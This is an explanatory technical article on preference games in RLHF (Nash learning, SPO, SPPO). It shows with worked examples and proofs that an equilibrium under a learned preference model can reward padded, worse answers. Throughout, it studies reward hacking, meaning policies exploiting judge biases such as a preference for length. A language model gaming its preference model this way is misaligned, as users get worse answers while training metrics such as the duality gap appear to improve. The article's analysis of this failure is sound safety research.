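# Why Nash equilibria of preference games do not protect against flaws in the preference model

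## How two policies compete under a learned preference model

Companies that build chatbots usually finish training a language model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, and a second model, the preference model, learns from their choices to predict which of two responses people would prefer. The language model then trains on those predictions, because people can't judge every response it writes. Since late 2023, some researchers have turned this last step into a game. Two language models answer the same prompt, the preference model determines how often each answer wins, and training aims for a language model that no other beats. When both players use such a model, they are in a Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy alone.

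Some of the researchers who introduced preference games hoped to avoid reward hacking, a familiar failure of RLHF. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes reward hacking as behaviour that maximises the specified reward but departs from the intended objective. Whether preference games avoid it depends a great deal on what decides the winner.

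### From human votes to a preference model

A preference model learns from people's choices between two responses to the same prompt. On compar:IA, a public site of the French government, visitors see two models' answers together and vote for one. These votes are noisy, and *compar:IA* (2026) warns that some visitors may not read both answers carefully and that longer, more confident or more conversational answers may win votes even when their information is no better.

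The true preferences behind the votes are P\*(y ≻ y' | x), the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers response y to response y' after prompt x. Nobody observes P\* directly, so every method below needs some estimate of it.

The older kind of estimate is a reward model, which gives each single response a score r(x, y). People supply comparisons and not scores, so developers need an assumption that links the two. Nearly all of them use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

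P(y ≻ y' | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(x, y') − r(x, y)))

The probability that one response is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of log 9, about 2.2 points, gives 90 percent. Developers fit the reward model by choosing the scores that make the recorded votes most probable, and then train the language model to write responses with high scores.

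Scores put all responses in a single order, and a group of people may not have one. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), Munos, Valko and colleagues give an example with three people and three responses, here A, B and C:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | C | A | B |
| Person 2 | B | C | A |
| Person 3 | A | B | C |

Each person is consistent, yet two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The group's preferences are intransitive, meaning that they form a cycle. To match them, a reward model would need r(A) > r(B), r(B) > r(C) and r(C) > r(A) all at once, which is impossible. If the data contain the same number of votes on each pair, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three responses the same score. It therefore predicts that 50 percent of people prefer A to B, when the true figure is 67 percent, and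 makes the same error on the other two pairs.

A preference model takes the prompt and both responses together and returns one number, P̂(y ≻ y' | x), its estimate of P\*, instead of scoring each response separately. Munos and colleagues built theirs from a language model, using a prompt that asked which of two summaries was better. They converted one of its outputs into a number between 0 and 1, then trained it on 92,820 human comparisons of summaries. Such a model can represent the cycle above because its estimates don't have to fit a single ranking.

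The preference model can also be wrong. On test comparisons about which the human raters had been confident, it matched the raters' choices about 78 percent of the time at its peak, slightly more than the 76 percent for a reward model of the same size.

### The game

A policy, in this literature, is a language model seen as a rule that gives each possible response to a prompt a probability. To set policy π against policy π', draw a prompt, let each policy write a response, and ask P̂ how likely the first is to win. The average over many prompts and responses is the expected win rate:

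P̂(π ≻ π') = average of P̂(y ≻ y' | x), with y drawn from π and y' from π'

The game also requires P̂(y ≻ y') + P̂(y' ≻ y) = 1, so that whatever one player gains the other loses. Real judge models do not meet this condition without correction. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for models that judge responses, reports that these models on average favour whichever response comes first, in every language and on every criterion. Averaging the verdicts from both orders makes the two probabilities sum to 1 but does not correct any other error.

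The objective is then

max over π of min over π' of P̂(π ≻ π')

The inner step finds the opponent that does best against each candidate π, and the outer step picks the candidate whose worst result is the least bad. No candidate can guarantee a win rate above one half, because the opponent might be an exact copy, and a policy beats its copy exactly half the time. Von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem shows that some policy does guarantee one half.

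Suppose P̂ has learned the cycle correctly. A policy that always answers A loses two times in three to a policy that always answers C, and policies that always answer B or always answer C can be beaten in the same way. The equilibrium is the policy that picks A, B and C with equal probability, which wins exactly half the time against every opponent.

Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) proved in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that one language model can play both sides of the game. If two identical copies of a policy use the same learning rule, they stay identical throughout training. Their win probabilities add up to one, so the game looks the same from either side, and both copies receive the same feedback and make the same update at every step. The second copy is therefore unnecessary, and a single policy can train on comparisons between its own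 responses, which is called self-play. In their theorem, the average of the successive policies approaches the equilibrium, but the last policy may not.

### Three ways to look for the equilibrium

Munos and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, introduced the game for language models in December 2023 under the name Nash learning from human feedback. In their algorithm, Nash-MD, the current policy writes one response to a prompt and an opponent writes the other. The opponent is a blend of the current policy and the reference policy, the model from which training starts. If P̂ gives the current policy's response more than an even chance of being preferred, the update raises that response's probability, and otherwise lowers it. A KL penalty discourages the policy from moving away from the reference policy. One setting controls the blend, ranging from zero, where the policy plays itself,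 to one, where it always plays the reference policy. Munos and colleagues use the blend because successive policies may circle the equilibrium without settling under plain self-play. With the blend, they proved that the last policy converges to the equilibrium of the penalised game in an idealised version that stores every probability separately.

Swamy and colleagues followed in January 2024 with self-play preference optimization, or SPO. They took their target from social choice theory, the study of how groups choose, where this equilibrium is called the minimax winner and has been studied since the 1960s. SPO samples several attempts from the current policy, compares them with one another, and uses each attempt's share of wins as its reward in a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The reward changes with the policy, since an attempt that beats most of an early policy's output may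 beat only half of a later one's. Their experiments used simulated control tasks, such as steering a four-legged robot, and no language models. The comparisons came from rules that the researchers had written and could query at will, so the experiments did not test the effect of a mistaken P̂. They described how to use a preference model fitted to a fixed dataset, but did not try it, and left "handling uncertainty in learned preference functions" to future research.

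The nearly identical name SPPO belongs to a separate method, from *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024), by Wu, Sun and colleagues, who applied self-play to chatbots in May 2024. In each round the current policy writes five responses to every prompt. PairRM, a ready-made preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, compares them all, and each response gets an average win rate. Wu and colleagues keep the response that PairRM rates highest and the one it rates lowest, and retrain the policy so that

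log(new probability / old probability) ≈ η × (win rate − ½)

where η sets the size of the step. A response that wins exactly half its comparisons keeps its probability; one that wins more becomes likelier. They ran three rounds, each on about 20,000 fresh prompts, starting from the open models Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. PairRM did the judging in all three. It also helped to choose the training settings, because Wu and colleagues picked those that gave the best PairRM win rate on held-out prompts.

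Later work has extended the approach these papers introduced. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies the game to image generators and cites a version with more than two players, while *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) makes the players sensitive to risk. The two-player game remains the standard starting point, and *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), a survey, bases its account of alignment guarantees on it.

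### What moves and what stays fixed

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes Nash learning in two stages. Developers first fit a preference model, P̂, to a dataset of human choices, then look for the equilibrium of the game that P̂ defines. In the second stage, each update changes both the policy and its opponent, which is either the same policy or a mixture that includes it. P̂ stays fixed during this stage, and developers add no new human choices.

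Munos and colleagues also describe a variant without a learned preference model, in which people judge each pair as soon as the policy has written it. They point out that bias from an approximate preference model cannot then affect the result. This variant requires people to be available throughout training. Their own experiments used a learned model, as did those of Wu and colleagues.

Both papers use one symbol for the preference probability, whether it comes from people or from a trained model. A reader who has just learned that the symbol means "the probability that a random person prefers y" can easily mistake a theorem about the trained model P̂ for one about people.

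### What exploiting the preference model means

A common flaw is a preference for longer answers. Asked about the benefits of exercise, a chatbot could answer, "Regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles, and reduces stress." Or it could take about forty words to give the same three benefits, adding mentions of jogging, cycling and cortisol levels. This pair comes from *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), which used a language model to rewrite plain answers to exaggerate one feature at a time. The study then compared the choices of reward models and language-model judges with human majority votes. The models chose the wordier version in 60.1 percent of pairs. Across five features (length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness), they disagreed with the human majority 39.4 percent of the time.

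More recent figures mostly agree. *PRIMEAPE* found that when people call a comparison a tie and the judge model does not, the model picks the longer response 68.7 percent of the time. But two of the smaller models in that benchmark, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini, favoured length slightly less than people did, and *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that some of the best reward models overcorrect and penalise length. People often like longer answers too, so a preference for length is a flaw in P̂ only when it is stronger or weaker than the preference in P\*.

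Suppose that people prefer the padded answer to the short one 40 percent of the time, but P̂ predicts 60 percent. Before training, a policy always writes the short answer, and afterward it always writes the padded one. Its win rate against the original policy rises from 50 to 60 percent under P̂ but falls from 50 to 40 percent among people. This is preference-model exploitation, in which a policy gains under P̂ through responses that P̂ overrates and people do not prefer. It is a form of reward hacking, with P̂ in place of the reward. It requires no intention, since each update follows the win rates under P̂.

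Wu and colleagues trained the same Mistral model with SPPO and with a rival method, IPO, which they say can also reach the equilibrium when run in rounds. After three rounds of IPO, the model's average response had grown from 1,676 characters to 2,760, and PairRM ranked it above the SPPO model. They think this happened because IPO exploited PairRM's bias towards long answers.

PairRM was the judge in both training and that ranking, so a high rank could not show whether the responses had improved. The equilibrium condition also depends only on win rates under P̂, so a trained policy that no other policy beats under P̂ may still have exploited a flaw in the judge.

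## What the equilibrium theorem proves and what it leaves out

The mathematical case for preference games rests on one theorem. If π̂ is an equilibrium policy of the game that P̂ defines, then

P̂(π̂ ≻ π) ≥ ½ for every policy π

so no other policy wins more than half of its comparisons with π̂. The proof takes only a few lines. It is also the quickest way to see the limits of the guarantee, because the accuracy of P̂ never enters into it.

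### The proof

Take one prompt at a time, since a policy can choose its responses to each prompt separately. List every response that the language model could write, up to some maximum length, and enter P̂'s probability for every pair in one very large table. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, subtract one half from each entry, which turns win probabilities into margins:

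M(y, y') = P̂(y ≻ y') − ½

The margin is the win probability minus 0.5, so a win probability of 0.7 gives a margin of 0.2. The two probabilities for a pair sum to 1, so swapping the responses gives a probability of 0.3 and a margin of −0.2. The swap changes only the margin's sign, a property called antisymmetry. The margin between two policies, M(π, π'), is the average margin over the responses they generate, and every policy has a margin of zero against itself.

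A player who must reveal a policy first can't secure a margin above zero, because the opponent can copy it. A player who replies second can do the copying, and so gets at least zero. In symbols,

max over π of min over π' of M(π, π') ≤ 0 ≤ min over π' of max over π of M(π, π')

Von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that if both players may choose their responses at random, with any probabilities, the left and right sides are equal, so it makes no difference who reveals first. The left side is at most zero and the right side is at least zero, so both are zero. The policy π̂ achieves the maximum on the left, so its worst margin against any opponent is zero and its worst win rate is one half.

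The freedom to randomise matters here. In the earlier cycle of A, B and C, only the equal mixture guarantees one half.

The proof needed only a table of numbers and antisymmetry. If someone filled the upper half of the table with random numbers between 0 and 1, and the lower half so that each pair sums to 1, the theorem would still hold. It would also hold for a judge that reverses every human majority, with P̂ = 1 − P\*. Where the numbers come from doesn't matter either. *Direct Nash Optimization* (Rosset, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) defines the same equilibrium for any judge that the learner can query, and its experiments used GPT-4 as the judge.

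*Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) calls this equilibrium by its older names, "von Neumann winner" and "maximal lottery". The paper recommends it for intransitive preferences because it depends only on pairwise comparisons and always exists. Both properties are advantages, but because an equilibrium exists whatever the comparisons are, its existence is no evidence of their quality.

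The guarantee covers every possible policy π, including ones that nobody has trained, but it uses the same P̂ for every comparison, so it is narrower than "for every policy π" can suggest. If P̂ matched P\* on every pair, the guarantee would also hold for human preferences. When P̂ has errors, how much of the guarantee still holds for human preferences depends on how large the errors are and which responses they affect.

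### A winner that people rank last

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get red wine out of a carpet. Answer a gives steps that work. Answer b gives ordinary advice, less clearly. Answer h pads out a little weak advice with three paragraphs about carpets. People rank them in that order, but the preference model has learned to overrate padding:

| Comparison | True probability (P\*) | Learned probability (P̂) |
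|---|---|---|
| a beats b | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| a beats h | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| b beats h | 0.80 | 0.40 |

P̂ matches human preferences exactly when comparing a with b, but it is wrong about both comparisons that involve h. The equilibrium policy always answers h. Under P̂, h wins 55 percent of the time against a, 60 percent against b and 50 percent against itself, so no mixture of the three can beat it, even though people prefer a to h nine times in ten.

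More generally, if P̂ has a Condorcet winner (a response that beats every other response in pairwise comparison), always giving that response is the only equilibrium.

To see why, call the response c. A policy that always answers c wins at least half the time against everyone, so it is an equilibrium. Suppose that some other policy π were also an equilibrium, and that it answered c with a probability q below 1. An opponent who always answers c would tie with π whenever π answered c, and would win more than half of the other comparisons:

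P̂(c ≻ π) = ½ q + (sum over y ≠ c of π(y) × P̂(c ≻ y)) > ½

That contradicts the guarantee, so π was not an equilibrium.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved this result and its converse in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*. If no two responses tie exactly, an equilibrium that always gives one response exists only where there is a Condorcet winner. They had people's preferences in mind, but their proof uses only the entries of the table, so it also applies to h, whether or not people agree with h.

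If one response beats every other, the equilibrium always plays it, however small the margins. Liu and colleagues give an example with four responses. Three form a cycle, and the fourth beats them with probabilities of only 0.53, 0.52 and 0.51, so the equilibrium always plays the fourth. A padded answer could win in the same way, even if it beat its closest rival with a probability of only 0.51.

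Here the game can do worse than the reward model it was meant to replace. Suppose developers fit Bradley-Terry scores to the learned probabilities in the carpet example, with equal weight on each pair. This fit ranks responses by their total wins. Response a collects 0.70 + 0.45 = 1.15 wins and h collects 0.55 + 0.60 = 1.15, so they get the same score. The fit takes account of a's large lead over b, but the equilibrium ignores it and never plays a, because h beats a directly. With some other probabilities, the reward model would also put h first.

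Changing how much a win counts does not help much either. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) covers games in which the payoff is a function Ψ of the win probability. It shows that a Condorcet winner remains the equilibrium whenever Ψ(t) is at least Ψ(½) for every t above one half and less than Ψ(½) for every t below it. Rounding each probability to a win or a loss meets this condition, and so does squaring it. In all such games, the equilibrium in the carpet example is still to answer h every time. A payoff function that breaks the condition might avoid h, but it would also fail to select the Condorcet winner in some games where the judge is right.

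A judge with no information can still produce a winner. If a coin toss settles each of the three comparisons, each answer has a one in four chance of beating both others and becoming the sole equilibrium. In the remaining quarter of cases, the results form a cycle.

### Two meanings of exploitability

Game theorists call a strategy exploitable when some opponent can beat it. A rock-paper-scissors player who always plays rock is exploitable, since an opponent can switch to paper and win every round. The usual measure is the duality gap, which in a preference game comes to

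gap(π) = 2 × (the best win rate any opponent can get against π) − 1

The gap is 0 when no opponent wins more than half the time, and 1 when some opponent always wins.

In preference-model exploitation, a policy gains from a weakness in the preference model P̂ rather than in another policy. A policy can be impossible for other policies to exploit because it exploits P̂ so thoroughly.

In the carpet example, the gap has one value under P̂ and another under P\*:

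| Policy | Gap under P̂ | Gap under P\* |
|---|---|---|
| Always a | 0.1 | 0 |
| Always b | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Always h | 0 | 0.8 |
| Each a third of the time | 0.1 | 0.4 |

For the third row, an opponent does best under P̂ by also answering h, which wins half the time and gives 2 × 0.5 − 1 = 0. When people judge the answers, an opponent does best by always answering a, which wins 90 percent of the time and gives 2 × 0.9 − 1 = 0.8.

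Suppose training starts from the equal mixture and finds the equilibrium. The gap under P̂ falls from 0.1 to 0, so a researcher who plots it during training will see the method appear to work. Meanwhile, the gap under P\* doubles from 0.4 to 0.8. Always answering a, the policy people like best, has a larger gap under P̂ than the policy they like least.

To interpret a duality gap, we need to know which preferences define it. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) defines the gap under P\*, but its algorithms can use only P̂, so its upper bound on the gap grows with the error of P̂. Chen and colleagues define the gap under whichever preference table the algorithm receives. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, do the same in a game with a KL penalty. They measure how far a policy's value against its best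 opponent falls below one half, and also call this shortfall the "exploitability gap".

The two meanings are easy to confuse. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* describes the equilibrium policy as "resistant to exploitation by competing policies", which is correct as long as the claim is limited to competing policies. The survey also calls a small duality gap "a formal certificate of approximate alignment". That would be right if the payoffs were people's preferences, but the survey notes that the payoff is usually given by a preference model. In that case, the policy that always answers h would have a duality gap of zero and would therefore earn the certificate.

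Munos and colleagues were more careful when they introduced the method. They wrote that the equilibrium policy's responses are preferred "as determined by the preference model", which is the strongest claim the theorem supports.

### When the error forms a cycle

Preference games attracted interest partly because they can handle cycles, but an error in the preference model can also create a cycle. Suppose people's preferences are the same as before, but P̂ learns that a beats b with probability 0.7, b beats h with probability 0.6, and h beats a with probability 0.6. P̂ has the right winner in the first two comparisons and the wrong one in the third, where most people prefer a to h.

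No answer beats both of the others under P̂, so the equilibrium has to mix them. It gives a and b a probability of 25 percent each and h, the worst answer, 50 percent.

The weights follow from the margins, which are 0.2 for a over b, 0.1 for b over h, and 0.1 for h over a. At the equilibrium each answer must win exactly half the time against the mixture. If one of them won more, an opponent could play it all the time and beat the mixture. None can win less either, because the average over the mixture is the policy's win rate against itself, which is one half. For a to break even, its gains against b must equal its losses to h:

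0.2 × (share of b) = 0.1 × (share of h)

so h must appear twice as often as b. For h to break even, its gains against a must equal its losses to b:

0.1 × (share of a) = 0.1 × (share of b)

so a and b appear equally often. In any cycle of three, the same reasoning makes each answer's share proportional to the margin between the other two.

This rule holds because an opponent is tempted to play a when a has a large lead over b, and the mixture has to contain enough of h, the answer that beats a, to remove that temptation. The share of h therefore depends on how strongly P̂ favours a over b, a comparison that doesn't involve h and that P̂ gets right. If P̂ put the chance of a beating b at 90 percent, the share of h would rise from one half to two thirds.

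Liu and colleagues welcome mixed equilibria because a policy that gives several responses can preserve minority preferences. They also expect such equilibria to be common. In their model, each person ranks all the responses at random, with some responses more likely to rank high than others. As the number of responses n grows, the chance of a Condorcet winner shrinks towards zero, roughly as 1/√n when three people vote. Their argument is reasonable when the cycle comes from people's preferences, but in the carpet example it comes from P̂. People's preferences as a group contain no cycle there, and only one person in ten prefers h to a, yet h makes up half of the output. A developer who saw only the trained policy and P̂ could not distinguish this mixture from one that reflects real disagreement.

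The equilibrium can also change abruptly. Hold the other two learned probabilities fixed and let b's lead over h shrink:

| P̂(b beats h) | Share of a | Share of b | Share of h | Gap under P\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.600 | 25% | 25% | 50% | 0.50 |
| 0.550 | 14% | 29% | 57% | 0.57 |
| 0.510 | 3% | 32% | 65% | 0.65 |
| 0.501 | under 1% | 33% | 66% | 0.66 |
| 0.499 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.80 |

As b's lead over h shrinks to zero, h's share of the equilibrium approaches two thirds and the share of a, the best answer, approaches zero, even though P̂'s comparisons of a with b and h have not changed. When P̂'s preference for b over h is exactly 0.5, every mixture of b and h with at least two thirds h is an equilibrium. Once the lead reverses, h beats both other answers, which makes it P̂'s Condorcet winner, and its share jumps to 100%.

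The last two rows differ by 0.2 percentage points in one learned probability. Munos and colleagues' preference model disagreed with confident human raters in about 22 percent of test comparisons, so developers can't expect to know which of the two rows applies to their own model.

Munos and colleagues list smoothness as one advantage of the equilibrium. In their example, three kinds of people in nearly equal numbers have preferences that together form a cycle. A small change in those numbers shifts the equilibrium weights slightly, but it switches which response a reward model scores highest. The equilibrium is smooth in this example because every preference margin starts at about 0.17, which is too large for a small change to reverse. If a margin does reverse and break the cycle, the equilibrium jumps.

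### Faster convergence to the same equilibrium

Much of the later theory concerns how quickly an algorithm finds the equilibrium. For Nash-MD, Munos and colleagues proved that after T updates

KL(π\*, π_T) ≤ 8 / (τ² (T + 1))

Here π_T is the current policy and τ is the strength of the KL penalty. The target, π\*, is the equilibrium of the game with that penalty. KL measures the difference between two sets of probabilities and is zero when they are identical.

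With τ = 0.1, the bound is 0.1 after 7,999 updates and 0.05 after 15,999. A bound of 0.1 means that the probability of any response or group of responses is within about 22 percentage points of its equilibrium value. Doubling the number of updates roughly halves the bound, and halving τ quadruples it.

The right-hand side contains τ and T but no measure of how well P̂ matches P\*. The same bound would therefore hold whether the comparisons came from people or from P̂, but with P̂ the policy approaches the equilibrium of P̂ rather than that of people's preferences.

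Several groups have since improved on Nash-MD or proved similar results under more realistic conditions. Chen and colleagues compare methods by how many updates they need to reduce the duality gap to a small value δ in the game without a penalty. The number grows as 1/δ² for SPPO, the method Wu and colleagues applied to chatbots, and as 1/δ for the fastest of the other earlier methods in the comparison. For optimistic multiplicative weights update, the algorithm Chen and colleagues study, it grows only as log(1/δ) after an initial phase. Lowering the gap from 0.1 to 0.001 multiplies these three terms by 10,000, 100 and 3.

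That is a large improvement if the equilibrium is worth reaching. In the cyclic version of the carpet example, the policy settles sooner on giving the padded answer half the time. The result doesn't cover the first version, because Chen and colleagues assume an equilibrium that gives every response some probability, and a Condorcet winner rules that out.

*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) adds another method whose final policy converges, at a speed that depends on the structure of the preferences. Most of the proofs assume the algorithm can set each response's probability separately, but a neural network changes all of them at once through shared parameters. Tiapkin and colleagues prove convergence for policies with shared parameters, under some conditions on how smoothly the probabilities respond to changes in those parameters.

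Their algorithm needs only a sample vote on each pair of responses, not the preference probabilities themselves. The votes could come from a person or from a preference model. The proof is the same in both cases, but in the carpet example votes from people would lead the policy towards a, and votes from the first P̂ would lead it towards h.

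## What the penalty for leaving the reference policy adds

In the carpet example, the equilibrium policy always answers h, however rarely the original model gave that answer. With the KL penalty used in Nash-MD and many later methods, the policy almost never answers h if the penalty is strong enough, but still answers h nearly every time if the penalty is weak.

### The penalised game

Write μ for the reference policy. For a single prompt, the distance between a policy and μ is

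KL(π, μ) = sum over y of π(y) × log(π(y) / μ(y))

It grows as π favours responses that μ rarely gives. Munos and colleagues subtract this distance from each player's payoff:

P̂_τ(π ≻ π') = P̂(π ≻ π') − τ KL(π, μ) + τ KL(π', μ)

The opponent's penalty is added to the first player's payoff, so identical policies still tie at one half. Munos and colleagues proved that this game has exactly one equilibrium for any positive τ.

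The penalty also weakens the equilibrium guarantee, which becomes

P̂(π ≻ π') ≥ ½ + τ KL(π, μ) − τ KL(π', μ)

An opponent further from the reference than π may now win more than half the time, even under P̂.

At equilibrium, π must be a best reply to itself. Suppose a player shifts a little probability from one response to another. The effect on the payoff depends on how the two responses compare on

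P̂(y ≻ π) − τ log(π(y) / μ(y))

If one response had a higher value than another, the player could gain by shifting probability towards it. At equilibrium the value is therefore the same for every response, and solving for π(y) gives

π(y) ∝ μ(y) × exp(P̂(y ≻ π) / τ)

where ∝ means that the right-hand side still needs rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1. The policy appears on both sides, so this is a fixed point: feeding π into the right-hand side returns π. Dividing the equation for one response by the equation for another gives their odds:

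π(y) / π(y') = μ(y) / μ(y') × exp((P̂(y ≻ π) − P̂(y' ≻ π)) / τ)

Both win rates lie between 0 and 1, so they differ by at most 1, and training can multiply the odds by at most exp(1/τ). This limit is about 2.7 for τ = 1, 22,000 for τ = 0.1 and 3 × 10⁴³ for τ = 0.01. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves the same limit for the ratio π(y)/μ(y) of a single response.

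Munos and colleagues tried values of τ from 0.005 to 0.02 for Nash-MD and chose 0.008, which gives a limit of about 10⁵⁴. At values this small, the limit rules out very little, and the outcome depends on how far apart the win rates are.

### The carpet example with a penalty

Suppose the reference policy gives answers a and b 49.5 percent of the time each and the padded answer h 1 percent of the time. P̂ is the first version from the carpet example, in which h narrowly beats both other answers. Averaging its probabilities over the policy's own answers gives two differences in win rate:

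win rate of a − win rate of b = 0.2 − 0.15 × (share of h)

win rate of h − win rate of a = 0.05 − 0.15 × (share of b)

At τ = 0.01, the first difference is large enough to nearly eliminate b. The second difference is then 0.05, so training multiplies the odds of h against a by exp(0.05/0.01) = exp(5), or 148. Those odds started at 1 to 49.5 and end at about 3 to 1, which gives h a probability of 75 percent. Halving τ to 0.005 squares the multiplier to 22,026, and the odds become 445 to 1.

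At τ = 0.1, answer b keeps a 12 percent share, so h leads a by only 0.032. The multiplier is exp(0.32), or 1.38, and h ends with a 2.4 percent share.

| τ | Share of a | Share of b | Share of h | Win rate against μ under P̂ | Win rate against μ among people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 45% | 1.1% | 51% | 51% |
| 0.1 | 86% | 12% | 2.4% | 57% | 57% |
| 0.02 | 80% | under 0.1% | 20% | 59% | 51% |
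| 0.01 | 25% | under 0.1% | 75% | 58% | 27% |
| 0.005 | 0.2% | under 0.1% | 99.8% | 57% | 15% |

A moderate penalty helps here. At τ = 0.1, the policy has learned to prefer a to b, which P̂ gets right, and has barely moved towards h. But reducing τ from 0.1 to 0.005 leaves the win rate under P̂ at 57 percent while lowering the win rate among people from 57 to 15 percent.

The penalty also smooths the sudden jump in the cyclic version of the example. With the same μ and τ = 0.1, h gets about 3.2 percent on either side of the point where the jump occurred.

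### The same protection without a game

The derivation used a payoff between 0 and 1 and a KL penalty. It did not need an opponent that adapts. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, define the objective behind IPO, the rival to SPPO in an earlier comparison, as the win rate against a fixed opponent ν minus the same penalty. Its solution is

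π(y) ∝ μ(y) × exp(P(y ≻ ν) / τ)

where P is the preference probability. The limit of exp(1/τ) follows exactly as before.

In the carpet example, optimizing against a fixed opponent even works better than solving the game. If ν is the reference policy and P̂ supplies the probabilities, a wins 59.9 percent of the time and h wins 57.4 percent, because a's large lead over b now counts. At τ = 0.01, the resulting policy gives h a probability of 0.2 percent, compared with 75 percent in the game. But this result depends on the numbers. If P̂ gave h a 65 percent chance of beating a, h would also have the highest win rate against the reference, and with a weak enough penalty it would get most of the probability.

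Bradley-Terry scores are unbounded, unlike win rates, so the scores of two responses can differ by any amount, depending on the data. When a policy maximises a score r minus the penalty, training multiplies the odds of y over y' by exp((r(y) − r(y')) / τ). If the model gives y a 99.9 percent chance of beating y', the scores differ by log 999, or about 6.9. At τ = 0.1, the multiplier is then 999¹⁰, or about 10³⁰, whereas with win rates it is at most about 22,000.

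Azar and colleagues consider the extreme case, in which every recorded vote favours y. The best-fitting score difference is then infinite, and the optimal policy never gives y', whatever the value of τ. Small samples make this likely. If 80 percent of people prefer y, three voters will all choose it about half the time. They add that reward models in practice underfit such data, which keeps the scores finite. They think the danger is greater with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on the recorded comparisons without a separate reward model.

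The same value of τ therefore means different things in different objectives. Munos and colleagues used 0.05 for their reward-model baseline and 0.008 for Nash-MD, but those numbers alone do not show which policy was freer to move away from the reference policy.

Unbounded scores allow a further failure. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the learned reward as true utility plus an error. They prove that if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are not especially rare, some policies earn an arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference, while being no more useful than it. Such a policy might give responses that score above 1,000 with a probability of one in a thousand, which adds about 1 to its average reward. If the threshold rises and the probability falls in proportion, the gain remains and the KL divergence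 shrinks.

A win rate rules out this trade, because moving 1 percent of the probability onto a response can add at most 1 percentage point. Kwa and colleagues also say that a bounded reward prevents the failure. They found that the scores of two open reward models were consistent with light tails, so the danger may be small for current reward models too. They prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of an unbounded true utility, utility grows without limit as the penalty weakens. In the carpet example, the error is not independent of quality, because P̂ overrates the worst answer.

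### Distance from the reference and doubt about P̂

The fixed-point formula depends on μ, τ and P̂'s win rates, but not on how many comparisons support each win rate. Suppose we replace h with a rare answer g that people really do prefer to a 55 percent of the time and to b 60 percent of the time, and that P̂ gives these rates correctly. At τ = 0.1, g also gets only 2.4 percent, so the penalty restrains the good change exactly as much as the bad one.

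Munos and colleagues motivate the penalty with cases where the preference model P̂ is more accurate on responses typical of the reference policy μ, perhaps because μ generated P̂'s training data. In those cases, a response's distance from μ is a rough guide to how uncertain P̂'s judgments are. If the data came from other models, a response could be rare under μ but well represented in the data, or the reverse.

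Even when the reference policy did generate the data, KL rises very slowly as responses become rarer. Suppose that P̂ gives a flawed response a 60 percent chance of beating every other response, and that the others tie with one another. If the flaw's share under μ is p, it gets more than half of the trained policy's output once

τ < 0.1 / log((1 − p) / p)

The threshold is τ = 0.022 for a flaw that starts at 1 percent and 0.007 for one that starts at one in a million, so making the flaw 10,000 times rarer allows a penalty only about three times weaker. The formula describes the end result of training, but a policy that learns from its own samples has to produce a very rare response before it can reinforce it, so a short run may stop well before reaching that result.

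Huang, Zhan and colleagues argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2025) that a penalty should instead follow the average of π(y)/μ(y), without the logarithm. They show that this average, a measure of coverage, limits how much a reward model's error can grow when the policy moves away from the responses the model was trained on. If a policy gives half its probability to a response that has a one-in-a-million chance under μ, its KL is 6.2 and its average ratio is 250,000. If that chance is one in a billion, KL rises only to 9.7, while the average ratio rises a thousandfold.

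Their proposed penalty, based on a distance called χ², grows with that average. For rewards between 0 and R and a penalty of strength β, it keeps the optimal policy's ratio to the reference below roughly 1 + R/β. With a KL penalty alone, the ratio can reach roughly exp(R/β).

### Two proofs that a KL penalty can fail

Huang and colleagues construct a case with rewards between 0 and 1, so bounding the payoff does not prevent the failure. The reference policy generates n comparisons, and people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. Two responses, one excellent and one worthless, are so rare under the reference policy that, with a probability of at least 6 percent, neither appears in the data. When neither appears, the data contain no evidence of which is which. The proof assumes that the fitted reward model then scores the worthless one higher.

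With a weak KL penalty, the policy puts too much probability on the worthless response, while with a strong one it learns too little from the informative comparisons. In a version with two prompts, the shortfall from a good, well-covered policy is at least a constant under the weak penalty and shrinks no faster than 1/log n under the strong one, where n is the number of comparisons. The χ² method achieves 1/√n. Halving the error at that rate takes four times as many comparisons, whereas at 1/log n it requires squaring the number.

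They also trained a one-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts. When they reduced β from 0.05 to 0.005, the win rate after one pass through the data fell from 55.8 to 14.7 percent for DPO and from 56.5 to 50.6 percent for the χ² method, with GPT-4o as the judge.

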